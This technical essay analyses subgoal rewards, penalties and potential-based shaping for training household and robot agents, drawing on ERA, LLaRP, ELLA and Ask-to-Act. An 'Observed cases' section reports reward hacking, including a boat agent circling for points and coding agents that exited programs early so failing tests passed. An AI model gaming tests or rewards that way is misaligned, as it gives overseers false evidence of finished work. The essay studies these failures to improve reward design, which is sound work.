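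In the fruit example, an agent trained with ERA's reward should look for the box only if this succeeds at least 29% of the time. With LLaRP's reward, the threshold is 40%. With the completion bonus alone, the threshold is zero because the safe plan gets no reward. The table also shows that when only the last step is uncertain, adding subgoals without raising the bonus makes the safe plan more attractive.

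Discounting favours the safe plan a little, because its rewards arrive sooner. Suppose that under the safe plan the agent washes the fruit at turns 5 and 10, and under the risky plan it reaches the three subgoals at turns 8, 16 and 24 and finishes the task at turn 25. With ERA's discount factor of 0.99, the threshold rises from 29% to 33%.

The agent is most likely to settle for subgoal rewards early in training, when it has had little practice at finishing the task. If it finishes 15% of the time when it tries, the risky plan of trying to finish earns 1.05 on average with ERA's reward, while the safe plan of collecting subgoal rewards and stopping earns 2. Training then makes the safe plan more likely, so the agent gets less practice at the risky one. With enough practice to finish 90% of the time, it would earn 6.3 on average from the risky plan. The agent may therefore never learn to finish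 the task, even though the best policy does.

A model that can already finish most tasks is less likely to get stuck collecting subgoal rewards. Before PPO, ERA's household agent completed 62% of tasks of the kinds it had seen, well above the threshold for two certain subgoals out of three. But that figure is an average, so the agent may still rarely succeed on some tasks, and a weaker starting model might be below the threshold on most tasks.

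The formula also assumes that a failed attempt earns nothing, which makes the risky plan look worse than it usually is. If the agent still reaches *m* subgoals when it fails, the threshold becomes

$$p = \frac{(k-m)\,r}{(K-m)\,r + S}$$

If the agent washes one piece of fruit in a failed attempt, the threshold falls from 29% to 17% with ERA's values and from 40% to 25% with LLaRP's. If a failed attempt reaches as many subgoals as the safe plan, the threshold is zero. This is common in household tasks. For example, an agent has to pick up an apple before putting it in the fridge, so it earns the subgoal reward on the way and loses nothing by continuing.

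### Penalties on the last steps

An agent keeps the subgoal rewards it has earned, so trying to finish the task can lower its total reward only through penalties. Suppose the agent has washed the apple and still has to put it in the fridge, but would make three invalid actions on average while trying. ERA deducts 1.5 in total for these actions. Success adds 5, made up of the completion bonus of 4 and 1 for meeting the last condition. Trying therefore raises the agent's expected reward only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. Below that, the agent gets more reward by spending its remaining turns on actions that aren't penalized, such as finding objects it has already found, because ERA has no penalty for time.

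With LLaRP's reward, the same three mistakes subtract 0.3. If the last step also counts as a subgoal, success adds 15, so attempting that step increases the expected reward when the chance of success is above 2%. If the last step earns only the bonus, the threshold is 3%. The slack penalty doesn't affect this comparison because an agent that wanders around incurs it too.

The definition of a mistake matters as well as the size of the penalty. In ERA, Chen and colleagues count an action as invalid if the agent tries to interact with an object that is not currently visible or put down one it isn't holding. An agent that misreads the image can therefore lose 0.5 for an action that would have been sensible if its reading had been correct.

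A large penalty would hinder LLaRP's agent more because it has to learn which of its 70 skills are possible, and Szot and colleagues note that most of them are invalid at any given step. An agent choosing at random would take more than 16 invalid actions in 32 turns and lose at least 1.6 in reward with their penalty. In ERA, the penalty is one eighth of the bonus. At that ratio, LLaRP's penalty would be 1.25, and an agent would lose 20 for 16 invalid actions, as much as it receives for finishing a task with two subgoals. Walking to a piece of furniture is valid if it is in the house, so the agent could avoid most penalties by walking around all the time.

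Chen and colleagues advise designers to make penalties large enough to discourage mistakes but not so large that the agent is too cautious to explore. Adding their penalties to the bonus did not visibly reduce the household agent's completion rate, but the agent could still have become more cautious on some tasks and more accurate on others.

Subgoal rewards can make it worthwhile for an agent to attempt a task despite penalties for invalid actions. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a task and expects one invalid action on the way to its first subgoal. The completion bonus adds 0.4 to its expected reward, less than the penalty of 0.5. If it also has a 60% chance of reaching a subgoal worth 1, its expected reward is 1.0 before the penalty and 0.5 after it. This could be one reason ERA's penalties and subgoal rewards worked better together than separately.

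### Does the bonus have to exceed everything else?

Chen and colleagues recommend a completion bonus larger than all the other rewards the agent could collect in an episode combined. ERA's bonus for household tasks is that large when a task has up to three subgoals. With four, the subgoal rewards add up to as much as the bonus.

The advice to make the completion bonus larger than the sum of the other rewards works well if the agent can finish for certain. A finished episode without penalties earns at least the bonus, and an unfinished one earns at most that sum, so finishing always earns more, even if the agent can repeat some subgoals.

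LLaRP shows that a reward can break this rule and still work. Four subgoals together earn 20 points, twice the completion bonus, yet the agent completed 99% of its training tasks. This is because Szot and colleagues took the subgoals from a plan that ends with the task completed. The agent keeps the subgoal rewards whatever it does next, so once it has reached all the subgoals, only finishing can earn it more, whether it already has 20 points or 50.

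Lack of practice explains LLaRP's failures on tasks with three objects better than the size of the completion bonus does. The agent completed 47% of unseen tasks of this kind, and in some failures it moved only two of the objects, which could suggest that it had learned to settle for subgoal rewards. If every pick-up and the first two placements counted as subgoals, the agent earned 25 points for them, compared with 10 for the bonus. But when Szot and colleagues continued training on 10,000 episodes of such tasks, the agent reached nearly perfect performance after about 500,000 steps, and they mention no change to the reward.

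Following the advice doesn't remove the conflict between collecting some subgoal rewards for certain and trying to finish the whole task, either. If the bonus equals the sum of the subgoal rewards, the threshold is *k*/2*K*, or 33% for two certain subgoals out of three. A larger bonus lowers the threshold, but the agent still does better by playing safe if its chance of finishing is below it. To lower the threshold to 10% in this example, the bonus would have to be 17 times the reward for one subgoal, and to lower it to 5%, 37 times.

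Such a large bonus weakens the effect of the subgoal rewards in GRPO. Suppose four attempts at a task reach three, two, one and no subgoals, and only the first finishes.

| Attempt | Advantage with a bonus of 4 | Advantage with a bonus of 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes with three subgoals | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Reaches two subgoals | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| Reaches one subgoal | −0.56 | −0.58 |
| Reaches none | −0.93 | −0.64 |

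With the smaller bonus, the attempt with two subgoals gets an advantage 0.74 higher than the attempt with none. With the larger bonus, the difference is only 0.12, so training hardly distinguishes between the failed attempts. The size of the bonus affects the advantages only in groups that contain a success, because otherwise no attempt earns the bonus.

The ratio of the completion bonus to the subgoal rewards is therefore a rough safeguard against unfinished tasks. The agent's incentive to finish depends more on whether it can repeat a subgoal for more reward, whether trying to finish puts other rewards at risk, and how much reward it is likely to lose by taking the remaining steps.

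### Who ends the episode?

In the standard versions of LLaRP and ERA, the episode ends automatically when the agent completes the task. The agent can't declare that it is done, so leaving a task unfinished means using up the remaining turns. Completing the task also cuts off any reward the agent could have kept collecting, as in the example of the robot arm's descriptions.

Szot and colleagues also tested a harder variant of LLaRP's tasks, in which the agent had to use a stop action and the episode failed if it did so too soon. Any invalid action also ended the episode. The completion rate on training tasks fell from 99% to 56%.

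A stop action lets an agent avoid future penalties. Under LLaRP's slack penalty, an agent with 20 turns left avoids 0.2 in penalties by stopping at once. Finishing would earn at least 10, so stopping gives a higher expected reward only if the agent's chance of finishing is below 2%. With a penalty of 0.1 per turn, the threshold would be 20%. A time penalty meant to make an agent finish faster can therefore teach it to quit, but LLaRP's is too small to explain much of the fall.

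The rule about invalid actions probably did more damage. In the standard version, the agent needed fewer than six turns on average to complete a training task. If it needed six valid actions in a row and chose an invalid one 9% of the time, it would complete only about 57% of its tasks in the harder version, even if it never stopped too soon. The rule also makes exploration difficult. An agent that chooses at random picks a valid action less than half the time, so fewer than one episode in 16 would include four valid actions in a row.

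The experiment can't confirm this because it changed both rules at once. Szot and colleagues also ran it only once, and the agent was still improving after 700 million steps, so 56% is not its final level. The older recurrent network they tested also fell, from 98% to 57%, so the problem was not specific to LLaRP. LLaRP's agent completed 61% in new houses, so the problem was not a failure to cope with them either. To find out whether the agent learned to settle for subgoals, researchers would have to train it with only the stop action added and count how many subgoals it had reached each time it stopped too soon.

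### Observed cases

The best-known example of an agent that collected rewards instead of finishing comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game. A human player would try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

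*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a loop similar to picking up an apple and putting it down again. In early experiments, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned a reward, while the rest carried no penalty.

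Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a policy exploiting unintended shortcuts that the reward allows. The paper also notes that language models typically get a reward only at the end of a response. This may be why most recent examples involve a false signal of completion rather than repeated subgoals. In 2025, for example, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that coding agents had learned during training to exit a program before all of its tests had run, so that incorrect work passed.

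A closer parallel comes from mathematics. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Jie Cheng and colleagues trained language models with a separate reward for each reasoning step. When they added these rewards up, the models learned to produce high-scoring steps, and training collapsed. They fixed this by valuing a line of reasoning by its lowest-scoring remaining step, so that adding more high-scoring steps no longer helped. The models solved written problems, not tasks in a simulated home, but their incentive resembles that of an agent that can repeat a subgoal for reward.

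There appears to be no clear published case of a language-model agent learning to collect subgoal rewards instead of finishing a household task. One reason may be that designers often reward each subgoal only once and check the state of the simulated house to confirm that the agent achieved it. Achieving a subgoal also usually brings the agent closer to finishing the task, unlike hitting the lagoon targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

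Another reason may be that the usual measurements would miss an agent that stalls after collecting its subgoal rewards. Suppose a task has two subgoals and the agent's average reward is 2 with ERA's values. It might reach both subgoals every time and never finish, or it might finish a third of its attempts and achieve nothing in the rest. The completion rate distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show whether an agent with a low rate is stalling after its subgoals or failing to reach them. Chen and colleagues sort ERA's failures into errors of perception, reasoning and planning, so an agent that stalled after washing the apple could be counted as a planning error. Counting the subgoals reached in failed episodes, and recording what the agent did with its remaining turns, would reveal such stalling.

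## Can subgoal rewards be added without changing which behaviour is best?

Subgoal rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if the agent loses the reward for a subgoal when it undoes that subgoal, and loses any subgoal rewards it still holds when the episode ends. Researchers call this method potential-based shaping. A failed attempt receives no overall reward for the subgoals it reached, so the method helps less when an agent rarely finishes the task.

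### Rewarding changes in a score

The designer first gives each state of the house a score, which researchers call its potential and write as Φ. In the apple task, the score could be the number of subgoals that are currently true: 0 at the start, 1 when the apple is in the gripper, and 2 when the fridge is open as well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can then add the following reward for a turn that takes the house from state *s* to state *s′*:

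$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

When the discount factor γ is 1, *F* is the change in the score. Picking up the apple gives a reward of 1 and putting it down gives −1, so an agent gains nothing by repeating the two. Discounting doesn't change this. If γ is 0.99, picking up the apple gives 0.99, and putting it down on the next turn gives −1, which is worth −0.99 at the time of the pick-up.

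*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, applies the idea to a simplified version of the bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3 points and moving away has no extra penalty, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so the agent does best by never arriving. If the extra reward is instead the change in a score that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3 points. The two steps together then lose 2 points, as they would without the extra reward.

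### Why the best policy stays the same

Over a whole episode, most of the scores cancel. For three turns, with Φ₀ as the score at the start and Φ₃ as the score at the end, the discounted sum is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3-\Phi_2)=\gamma^3\Phi_3-\Phi_0$$

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same result for an episode of *N* turns. If *G* is the original return and *G′* is the return with shaping, then

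$$G' = G + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't influence the starting score, Φ(*s*₀). If the score at the end is zero, shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount, so the policy with the highest average return stays the same. This also holds for an agent that sees only camera images, because the sum doesn't depend on what the agent sees. The simulator can calculate the score from the true state of the house.

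Klassen also goes through the proof for single actions. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the return that follows action *a* in state *s* if the agent acts optimally from then on. With shaping, this becomes *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Φ(*s*) is the same for every action available in that state, so their order doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to the returns of any other policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

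Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Other kinds of reward may still be harmless in a particular house. For example, if every route to the goal requires picking up the apple, rewarding the agent once for doing so may do no damage.

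The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. For example, if its penalties are so large that the best policy is to avoid risky actions, that policy will still be best after shaping.

### What has to happen at the end of an episode

Grześ shows with a small example why the final score matters. An agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 100 and a score of 10, the other with no reward and a score of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so for any γ above about 0.1, the agent does better by choosing the ending with no reward.

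The solution is to set the score to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ points out that this includes stopping at a step limit, where the agent could be in almost any state. A household episode can end in at least two ways, completion and time-out, so the designer has to apply the rule to both. If the score is set to zero only on completion, an agent that finishes the task loses its subgoal rewards, while one that runs out of time keeps them.

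The table uses the apple task as an example, with γ = 1 and ERA's rewards of 4 for completing the task and 1 for each subgoal. "Kept" means the agent receives each subgoal reward once and keeps it, as in ERA. "Paid back" means potential-based shaping with a final score of zero.

| Event | Kept | Paid back |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 4: picks up the apple | +1 | +1 |
| Turn 6: opens the fridge | +1 | +1 |
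| Either: puts the apple in the fridge at turn 7 | +4 | +4 − 2 |
| Or: wanders until the time-out at turn 30 | 0 | −2 |
| **Total if it finishes** | **6** | **4** |
| **Total if it runs out of time** | **2** | **0** |

With γ at 0.99, the agent also loses a small amount of reward on each turn it has a positive score. At a score of 2, this deduction is 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02 per turn. The discounted sum of the subgoal rewards, the per-turn deductions and the final deduction is still exactly zero.

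ERA's subgoal rewards are close to potential-based. Suppose the score is the number of subgoals the agent has reached at least once. This score never falls, so with γ at 1 each new subgoal earns 1 and repeating it earns nothing, as in ERA. Calculating the score requires a record of past subgoals, since a closed fridge may have been open earlier. The main difference is that ERA doesn't subtract the accumulated score at the end of the episode.

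That difference can change which policy is best. In the earlier fruit-and-box example, an agent with ERA's values should settle for two certain subgoals if its chance of finishing the whole task is below 29%. If the subgoal rewards are taken back at the time-out, the two subgoals are worth nothing then, so the agent should always try for the whole task.

Small changes to the formula can break the guarantee in other ways. DARS, the method that added subgoal rewards to GiGPO in ALFWorld, also rewards changes in a score, but usually limits each change to 0.3. If an agent's score fell by 0.54 in one turn and then rose by 0.27 in each of two turns, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.3 and rewards totalling 0.54, a net reward of 0.24 for returning to where it started. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical guarantee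 for a score that stays fixed during training, and treats whether it still holds under reward normalisation and other features of modern training as a separate question.

### Why the guarantee limits the benefit

Potential-based rewards speed up PPO only while its critic is inaccurate. Suppose the critic knows the exact value *V* of every state. With shaping, the exact value becomes *V* − Φ, and the temporal-difference residual from which GAE builds the advantage is

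$$\delta' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,[V(s') - \Phi(s')] - [V(s) - \Phi(s)] = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

All the Φ terms cancel, leaving the same residual as in training without shaping. The advantages and the policy update are therefore also the same.

If the critic instead predicts zero everywhere, the residual with shaping is *r* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). A critic that predicted Φ would produce the same residual without shaping. The subgoal rewards therefore give PPO an initial estimate of each state's value, which helps only to the extent that it is better than the critic's own.

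*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves a similar result for Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. The proof compares an agent that receives potential-based rewards with one that doesn't, but adds Φ to its initial estimates. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. If their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for each action, as they do with most common exploration rules, they also choose each action with the same probability.

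Wiewiora concludes that setting the initial estimates is simpler than shaping when the agent uses a table, but that shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous. A language-model agent resembles the continuous case because its critic is a large network, with no table entry for "apple in gripper" that a designer could set. With the same critic, PPO would calculate the same advantages whether the designer added Φ to the critic's output or used it to create shaping rewards.

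The next table shows how taking back the subgoal rewards affects the failed attempt that ends at the time-out. The calculation uses γ and λ of 0.99, as in ERA, and an untrained critic that predicts zero.

| Turn | Advantage, rewards kept | Advantage, rewards paid back |
|---|---|---|
| 4: picks up the apple | 1.96 | 0.39 |
| 6: opens the fridge | 1.00 | −0.62 |
| 7: starts to wander | 0 | −1.63 |
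| 30: time-out | 0 | −2.00 |

In both columns, the useful turns get more credit than the wandering. But in an attempt that reaches no subgoals, every turn gets zero credit, so with the repayment, opening the fridge gets less credit than aimless walking in that worse attempt. As the critic learns to predict the repayment, the negative values shrink towards zero. The credit for picking up the apple also disappears, unless holding it makes the agent more likely to finish. Potential-based rewards therefore give only temporary help to an agent that never finishes.

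A badly chosen score can even slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if an agent's initial estimates are too low, the number of steps it needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the environment. Klassen suggests using an estimate of the true value as the score, and gives an example from a grid world in which an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. The score is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. This number starts at 90% of the estimate for the direct route and falls by a fifth of that estimate with each flag.

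Even a perfect score doesn't by itself determine how fast an agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as the score on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the agent's ability to recognise good actions still depended on its initial estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites work proving that shaping speeds up some agents that learn a model of their environment. These results concern much simpler agents than a language model trained with PPO, so they are better evidence for how shaping affects learning than for how large the effect would be in a simulated home.

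### Why GRPO learns nothing from it

When γ is 1 and Φ is zero in the final state, potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every attempt in a GRPO group by −Φ(*s*₀). This amount is the same for the whole group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

In the earlier example of four attempts at the apple task, the totals were 5, 1, 1 and 0. If the reward for picking up the apple is later subtracted, the totals become 4, 0, 0 and 0, the same as with the completion bonus alone. If no attempt completes the task, all four totals are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

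*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same observation about tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal. If the final score is set to zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return. Its method therefore doesn't set the final score to zero, which gives up the general guarantee but means that failed attempts can have different returns.

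GiGPO's step advantages have the same problem, even though they take timing into account. GiGPO compares returns from the same state, and shaping lowers each of them by that state's score, so the differences between them don't change.

Mixing discount factors can make GRPO rank a better attempt below a worse one. Suppose a designer calculates the shaping rewards with γ at 0.99 and GRPO then adds them up without discounting. The small penalties for holding a positive score no longer cancel, so the attempt that reached two subgoals and timed out at turn 30 ends with −0.50, while an attempt that achieved nothing gets 0.

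### The Progress Reward Model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, tested potential-based rewards with a score written by a language model. They trained simulated robot arms on ten Meta-World tasks, such as closing a drawer or lifting an object out of a hole, and five ManiSkill tasks, such as picking up a cube. The policies were small networks with three layers of 256 units, not language-model agents, and were trained with PPO or soft actor-critic. Their inputs were positions and other measurements instead of camera images.

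GPT-4o wrote the score as Python code before training, in three steps:

1. It split the task into subtasks with short names such as "grasp object".
2. It wrote a function that identifies the current subtask from the state of the simulator.
3. It wrote a progress function that adds the number of completed subtasks to the progress on the current one, which runs from 0 to 1.

The arm then received the change in this score as its reward at each step, plus a bonus for success. The policy also received an encoding of the current subtask's name as input. Checking progress during training took little compute because the code ran without further calls to GPT-4o.

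With five random seeds per experiment, the method reached nearly 100% success on two hard tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. The methods that Zhang and colleagues compared it with stayed below 15%. This comparison is between whole systems, because the competing methods used different rewards and some didn't receive the subtask names.

A separate experiment on Meta-World tested the shaping formula more directly. Zhang and colleagues kept the subtask names but rewarded each step with the progress score itself instead of the change in the score. The reward per episode rose throughout training, while the success rate first rose and then fell. They explain that some failed attempts earned a high reward, which pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Learning remained stable when the reward was the change in the score.

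The example code in the paper suggests how this could happen. In the task of moving an object to a goal, the score is above 2 and approaches 3 as the arm carries the object closer, but the code sets the score to 1 when the object arrives. If the reward is the raw score, an arm that hovers at 2.7 for 400 of an episode's 500 steps collects 1,080 over those steps, compared with 400 for an arm that spends them at the goal. If the reward is the change in the score, the arm loses about 2 points once, on arrival, and a large enough success bonus outweighs that loss. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this drop, and the functions in the ablation may not all have had it.

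Rewarding the score at every step is much riskier than rewarding each subgoal once. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same contrast between rewarding the current score and rewarding its improvement. The ablation therefore strongly supports rewarding changes in progress, but it doesn't show that ERA's once-only rewards would cause a similar decline.

Zhang and colleagues also don't require the score to be zero when an episode ends. This probably mattered little in their longer episodes. With γ at 0.99, a score of 3 remaining after 500 steps is discounted to about 0.02 at the start. After a 30-turn household episode, it would be discounted only to 2.2, more than half of ERA's completion bonus.

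### ELLA pays back only after success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) uses a compromise that keeps some credit for failed attempts. It trained agents in BabyAI, a grid world with rooms, doors, keys and balls. For an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key", the agent received a small bonus for completing a relevant sub-instruction such as "go to the red ball". It could earn each bonus only once per episode. The policies were recurrent networks trained from scratch with PPO, so this is again indirect evidence about language-model agents.

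If the agent completes the main task, ELLA subtracts all its earlier bonuses from the final reward. Let *N* be the final turn, *r* with index *N* its original reward, and λ the size of one bonus (a different λ from the one in GAE). The new final reward is

$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t}\gamma^{\,t-N}\lambda$$

where the sum covers the turns *t* that earned a bonus. With γ at 0.99, bonuses at turns 4 and 6 and success at turn 7, the subtraction is 2.04λ. It is slightly more than 2λ because the agent received the bonuses earlier, when discounting reduced them less. A successful attempt therefore has exactly the return it would have had without bonuses.

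If the agent fails, it keeps the bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues considered subtracting them from failed attempts too, which would also preserve the best policy. They decided against it because every failed attempt would then have a return of zero, and the agent could lose the benefit of the extra rewards.

To stop an agent from preferring failure, they keep the bonus small:

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|\mathcal{G}_\ell|}$$

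Here *H* is the step limit, *r* with index *H* is the reward for finishing at the last possible step, and the denominator is the number of possible sub-instructions. One of their environments has a limit of 128 steps and 36 sub-instructions, and finishing at the last step earns 2. With γ at 0.99, λ must be below about 0.015. This bound is so low because it is calculated for the slowest possible success and an agent that collects every bonus. If the designer knew that the best policy needs at most 20 steps and that only two bonuses are available, the bound would rise to about 7. Mirchandani and colleagues found that such knowledge can allow larger bonuses and faster learning.

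The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that might fail either way, because the proof compares a failed attempt with one that is certain to finish. In the fruit example with ERA's values, the agent would keep only the 4 after success. The safe plan of settling for two subgoals would then be better whenever the chance of finishing is below 50%, up from 29% when the agent keeps the subgoal rewards, as in ERA. Deducting the bonuses only after success makes the safe plan more attractive unless the bonuses are small. At λ = 0.015 in the environment with 36 sub-instructions, the chance of finishing below which settling for two bonuses is better is at most about 5%.

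Across six environments, ELLA usually needed fewer attempts to learn than PPO without bonuses. It had no advantage where the sub-instructions were nearly as hard as the main task, and only a slight one where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions. Mirchandani and colleagues ran each method with three seeds and tested different bonus sizes, but they did not test a version that kept the bonuses after success. The results therefore support rewarding relevant sub-instructions, but they don't show how much subtracting the bonuses contributed.

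### Keeping or cancelling partial credit

The choice depends mainly on how the training algorithm uses rewards. With standard GRPO, a designer who cancels all partial credit might as well leave out the subgoal rewards. With PPO, cancelled rewards can still help a critic that has had little training, especially if the score is a good estimate of the agent's chance of finishing.

For an agent that rarely finishes, keeping partial credit is usually more useful than removing it, provided that each subgoal counts only once and is a step toward completing the task. Partial credit becomes risky when the agent can reach some subgoals by giving up on the task. A smaller subgoal reward reduces that risk.

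Designers can also gradually reduce the weight of the additional rewards to zero during training, as *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes and much as AtomicRL does for robot arms. The agent gets partial credit while it needs it and finishes training on the original reward. This removes the incentive to stop at the subgoals, but an agent that has already learned to stop there may by then complete too few tasks to relearn. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes three newer methods, PIES, PBIM and GRM, that convert other kinds of bonus into a form that preserves the best policy under certain assumptions.

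None of the household experiments with ERA, LLaRP or DARS compared runs that kept subgoal rewards with otherwise identical runs that cancelled them. A designer who keeps them can at least plot total reward and completion rate separately during training. If total reward keeps rising while the completion rate falls, as in the robot-arm ablation, the subgoal rewards are probably too large or too easy to collect.

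## What happens when the list of subgoals is incomplete or written by a language model?

If the list of subgoals leaves out a skill that the task requires, only the completion bonus rewards that skill, and the agent may never learn it. The clearest example is Ask-to-Act, in which a robot has to fetch a particular object after an ambiguous request. One agent earned rewards for reaching, picking up and placing the right object, but not for finding out which object the user wanted, and it did about as well as choosing at random. When a language model provided the rewards and also rewarded the agent's questions, the completion rate in unseen homes was 89.8%, compared with 34.9% without them. But language models make mistakes when they write or check subgoals, and the one in Ask-to-Act relied on information that isn't available in a real home.

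### A task in which the agent has to ask

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) built the task in Habitat 3.0, a later version of the simulator used for LLaRP. A user might say "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a house with two red cups, a white one and two green ones. Only one of the five is the right cup. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions about the object's appearance, location or size, such as "Is it on the kitchen counter?".

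The agent is LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 0.5 billion parameters. At each turn, it either chooses one of 116 skills, such as pick(apple) or navigate(coffee table), or writes a question. A grammar blocks any output that isn't a valid action. An additional network condenses each camera image from 729 tokens to four so the model can take in a long history of what it has seen. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 50 million steps in 63 furnished scenes and tested it in 20 others.

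The tests come in two versions. "Unseen scenes" have new layouts or new examples of familiar objects. "Unseen tasks" also require more questions than the training tasks did. For example, an agent that only had to tell two objects apart in training may face three or four.

### The reward formula

The full reward has the same structure as LLaRP's, with two additional terms for questions:

$$r_t = 10\,S_t + 2.5\,U_t + \frac{1}{K}\,Q_t - 0.05\,B_t - 0.01$$

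*S* and *U* stand for completion and subgoals, as in LLaRP's formula. *Q* is 1 when the agent asks a useful question, and *B* is 1 when it asks a question beyond its budget. *K* is the smallest number of questions that can identify the object. If a task needs three questions, each useful one earns 0.33, and the agent earns nothing for questions after the third.

A language model, Llama-3, wrote the subgoals and the lists of useful questions. Its prompt contained the instruction, a description of the object the user wanted, and a list of which objects were on which furniture. Most of this information comes from simulator state that the agent can't see. Llama-3 then listed every sequence of questions that could identify the object. If four cups are on the same table, asking what colour the cup is would be useful, but asking whether it is on the table would not.

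Ramrakhya and colleagues compared this reward with two that a program can calculate without a language model. The success reward is 10 for completing the task, minus 0.01 per step. The subgoal reward is given for going to the right object, picking it up, going to the right piece of furniture and placing the object there, but not for exploring the house or asking a question.

The table gives the paper's three measures, with values for unseen scenes before unseen tasks. SR is the completion rate in percent. ARS, the ambiguity-resolution efficiency score, is zero for a failed attempt. A successful attempt scores below 1 if the agent asks too few or too many relevant questions, or any irrelevant ones. The table shows the average ARS in percent. QR, the question ratio, is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum number needed.

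| Agent | SR, scenes | ARS, scenes | QR, scenes | SR, tasks | ARS, tasks | QR, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of object | 37.3 | – | – | 23.7 | – | – |
| Full reward, questions disabled | 33.7 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Success reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Subgoal reward | 34.9 | 30.7 | 3.8 | 16.5 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Full reward | 89.8 | 63.2 | 2.6 | 65.2 | 32.4 | 2.5 |

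With the success reward alone, the agent never finished a task or asked a question, as expected of an agent with no successful attempts to learn from.

The subgoal reward solved this exploration problem but not the task. Ramrakhya and colleagues describe the result as close to random. Their random baseline picks one of the objects that match the request, and a planner with full knowledge of the house then delivers it. The baseline scores 37.3%, about what guessing among two or three objects would give. The agent with subgoal rewards had apparently learned to find a cup and carry it to the table, but not to find out which cup was wanted.

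The agent did learn to ask questions. In unseen scenes, it asked 3.8 times as many as necessary but completed only about one percentage point more tasks than the agent that couldn't ask. On unseen tasks, it completed about six percentage points fewer. Either its questions were uninformative or it made little use of the answers.

The efficiency score suggests that the subgoal agent asked most of its surplus questions in failed attempts. In unseen scenes, its score is 88% of its completion rate, which under the stated formula means that most of its successful attempts contained exactly the right number of questions. But the published scores may not follow that formula exactly. Under the formula, an agent that asks nothing can score at most half its completion rate on tasks that need a question. That maximum is about 17 for the agent with questions disabled, but its published score is 25.7.

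### Why asking needed its own reward

Suppose there are three cups, each equally likely to be the right one, and the agent must ask two questions to identify it. Delivering the right cup earns 20 points, 10 for the four subgoals and 10 for completion. An agent that guesses averages 6.7 points, and one that asks and understands the answers gets nearly 20.

Despite this large difference, the agent has trouble discovering it. If it asks a good question but ignores the answer, it still gets 6.7, minus a small cost for the extra turn. If it could use answers but never asks, it also gets 6.7. Asking only starts to raise the return once the agent can do both. (Ramrakhya and colleagues don't specify whether the agent with subgoal rewards also received the completion bonus. Without it, all of these rewards are halved and the problem stays the same.)

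With the full reward, asking "Is it the red cup?" earns the agent 0.5 immediately, whichever cup it then picks up. Training therefore makes useful questions common before the agent has learned to use the answers. Many attempts then include an informative answer before the agent picks up a cup, so the subgoal reward for picking up the right one can teach it to use the answer when choosing.

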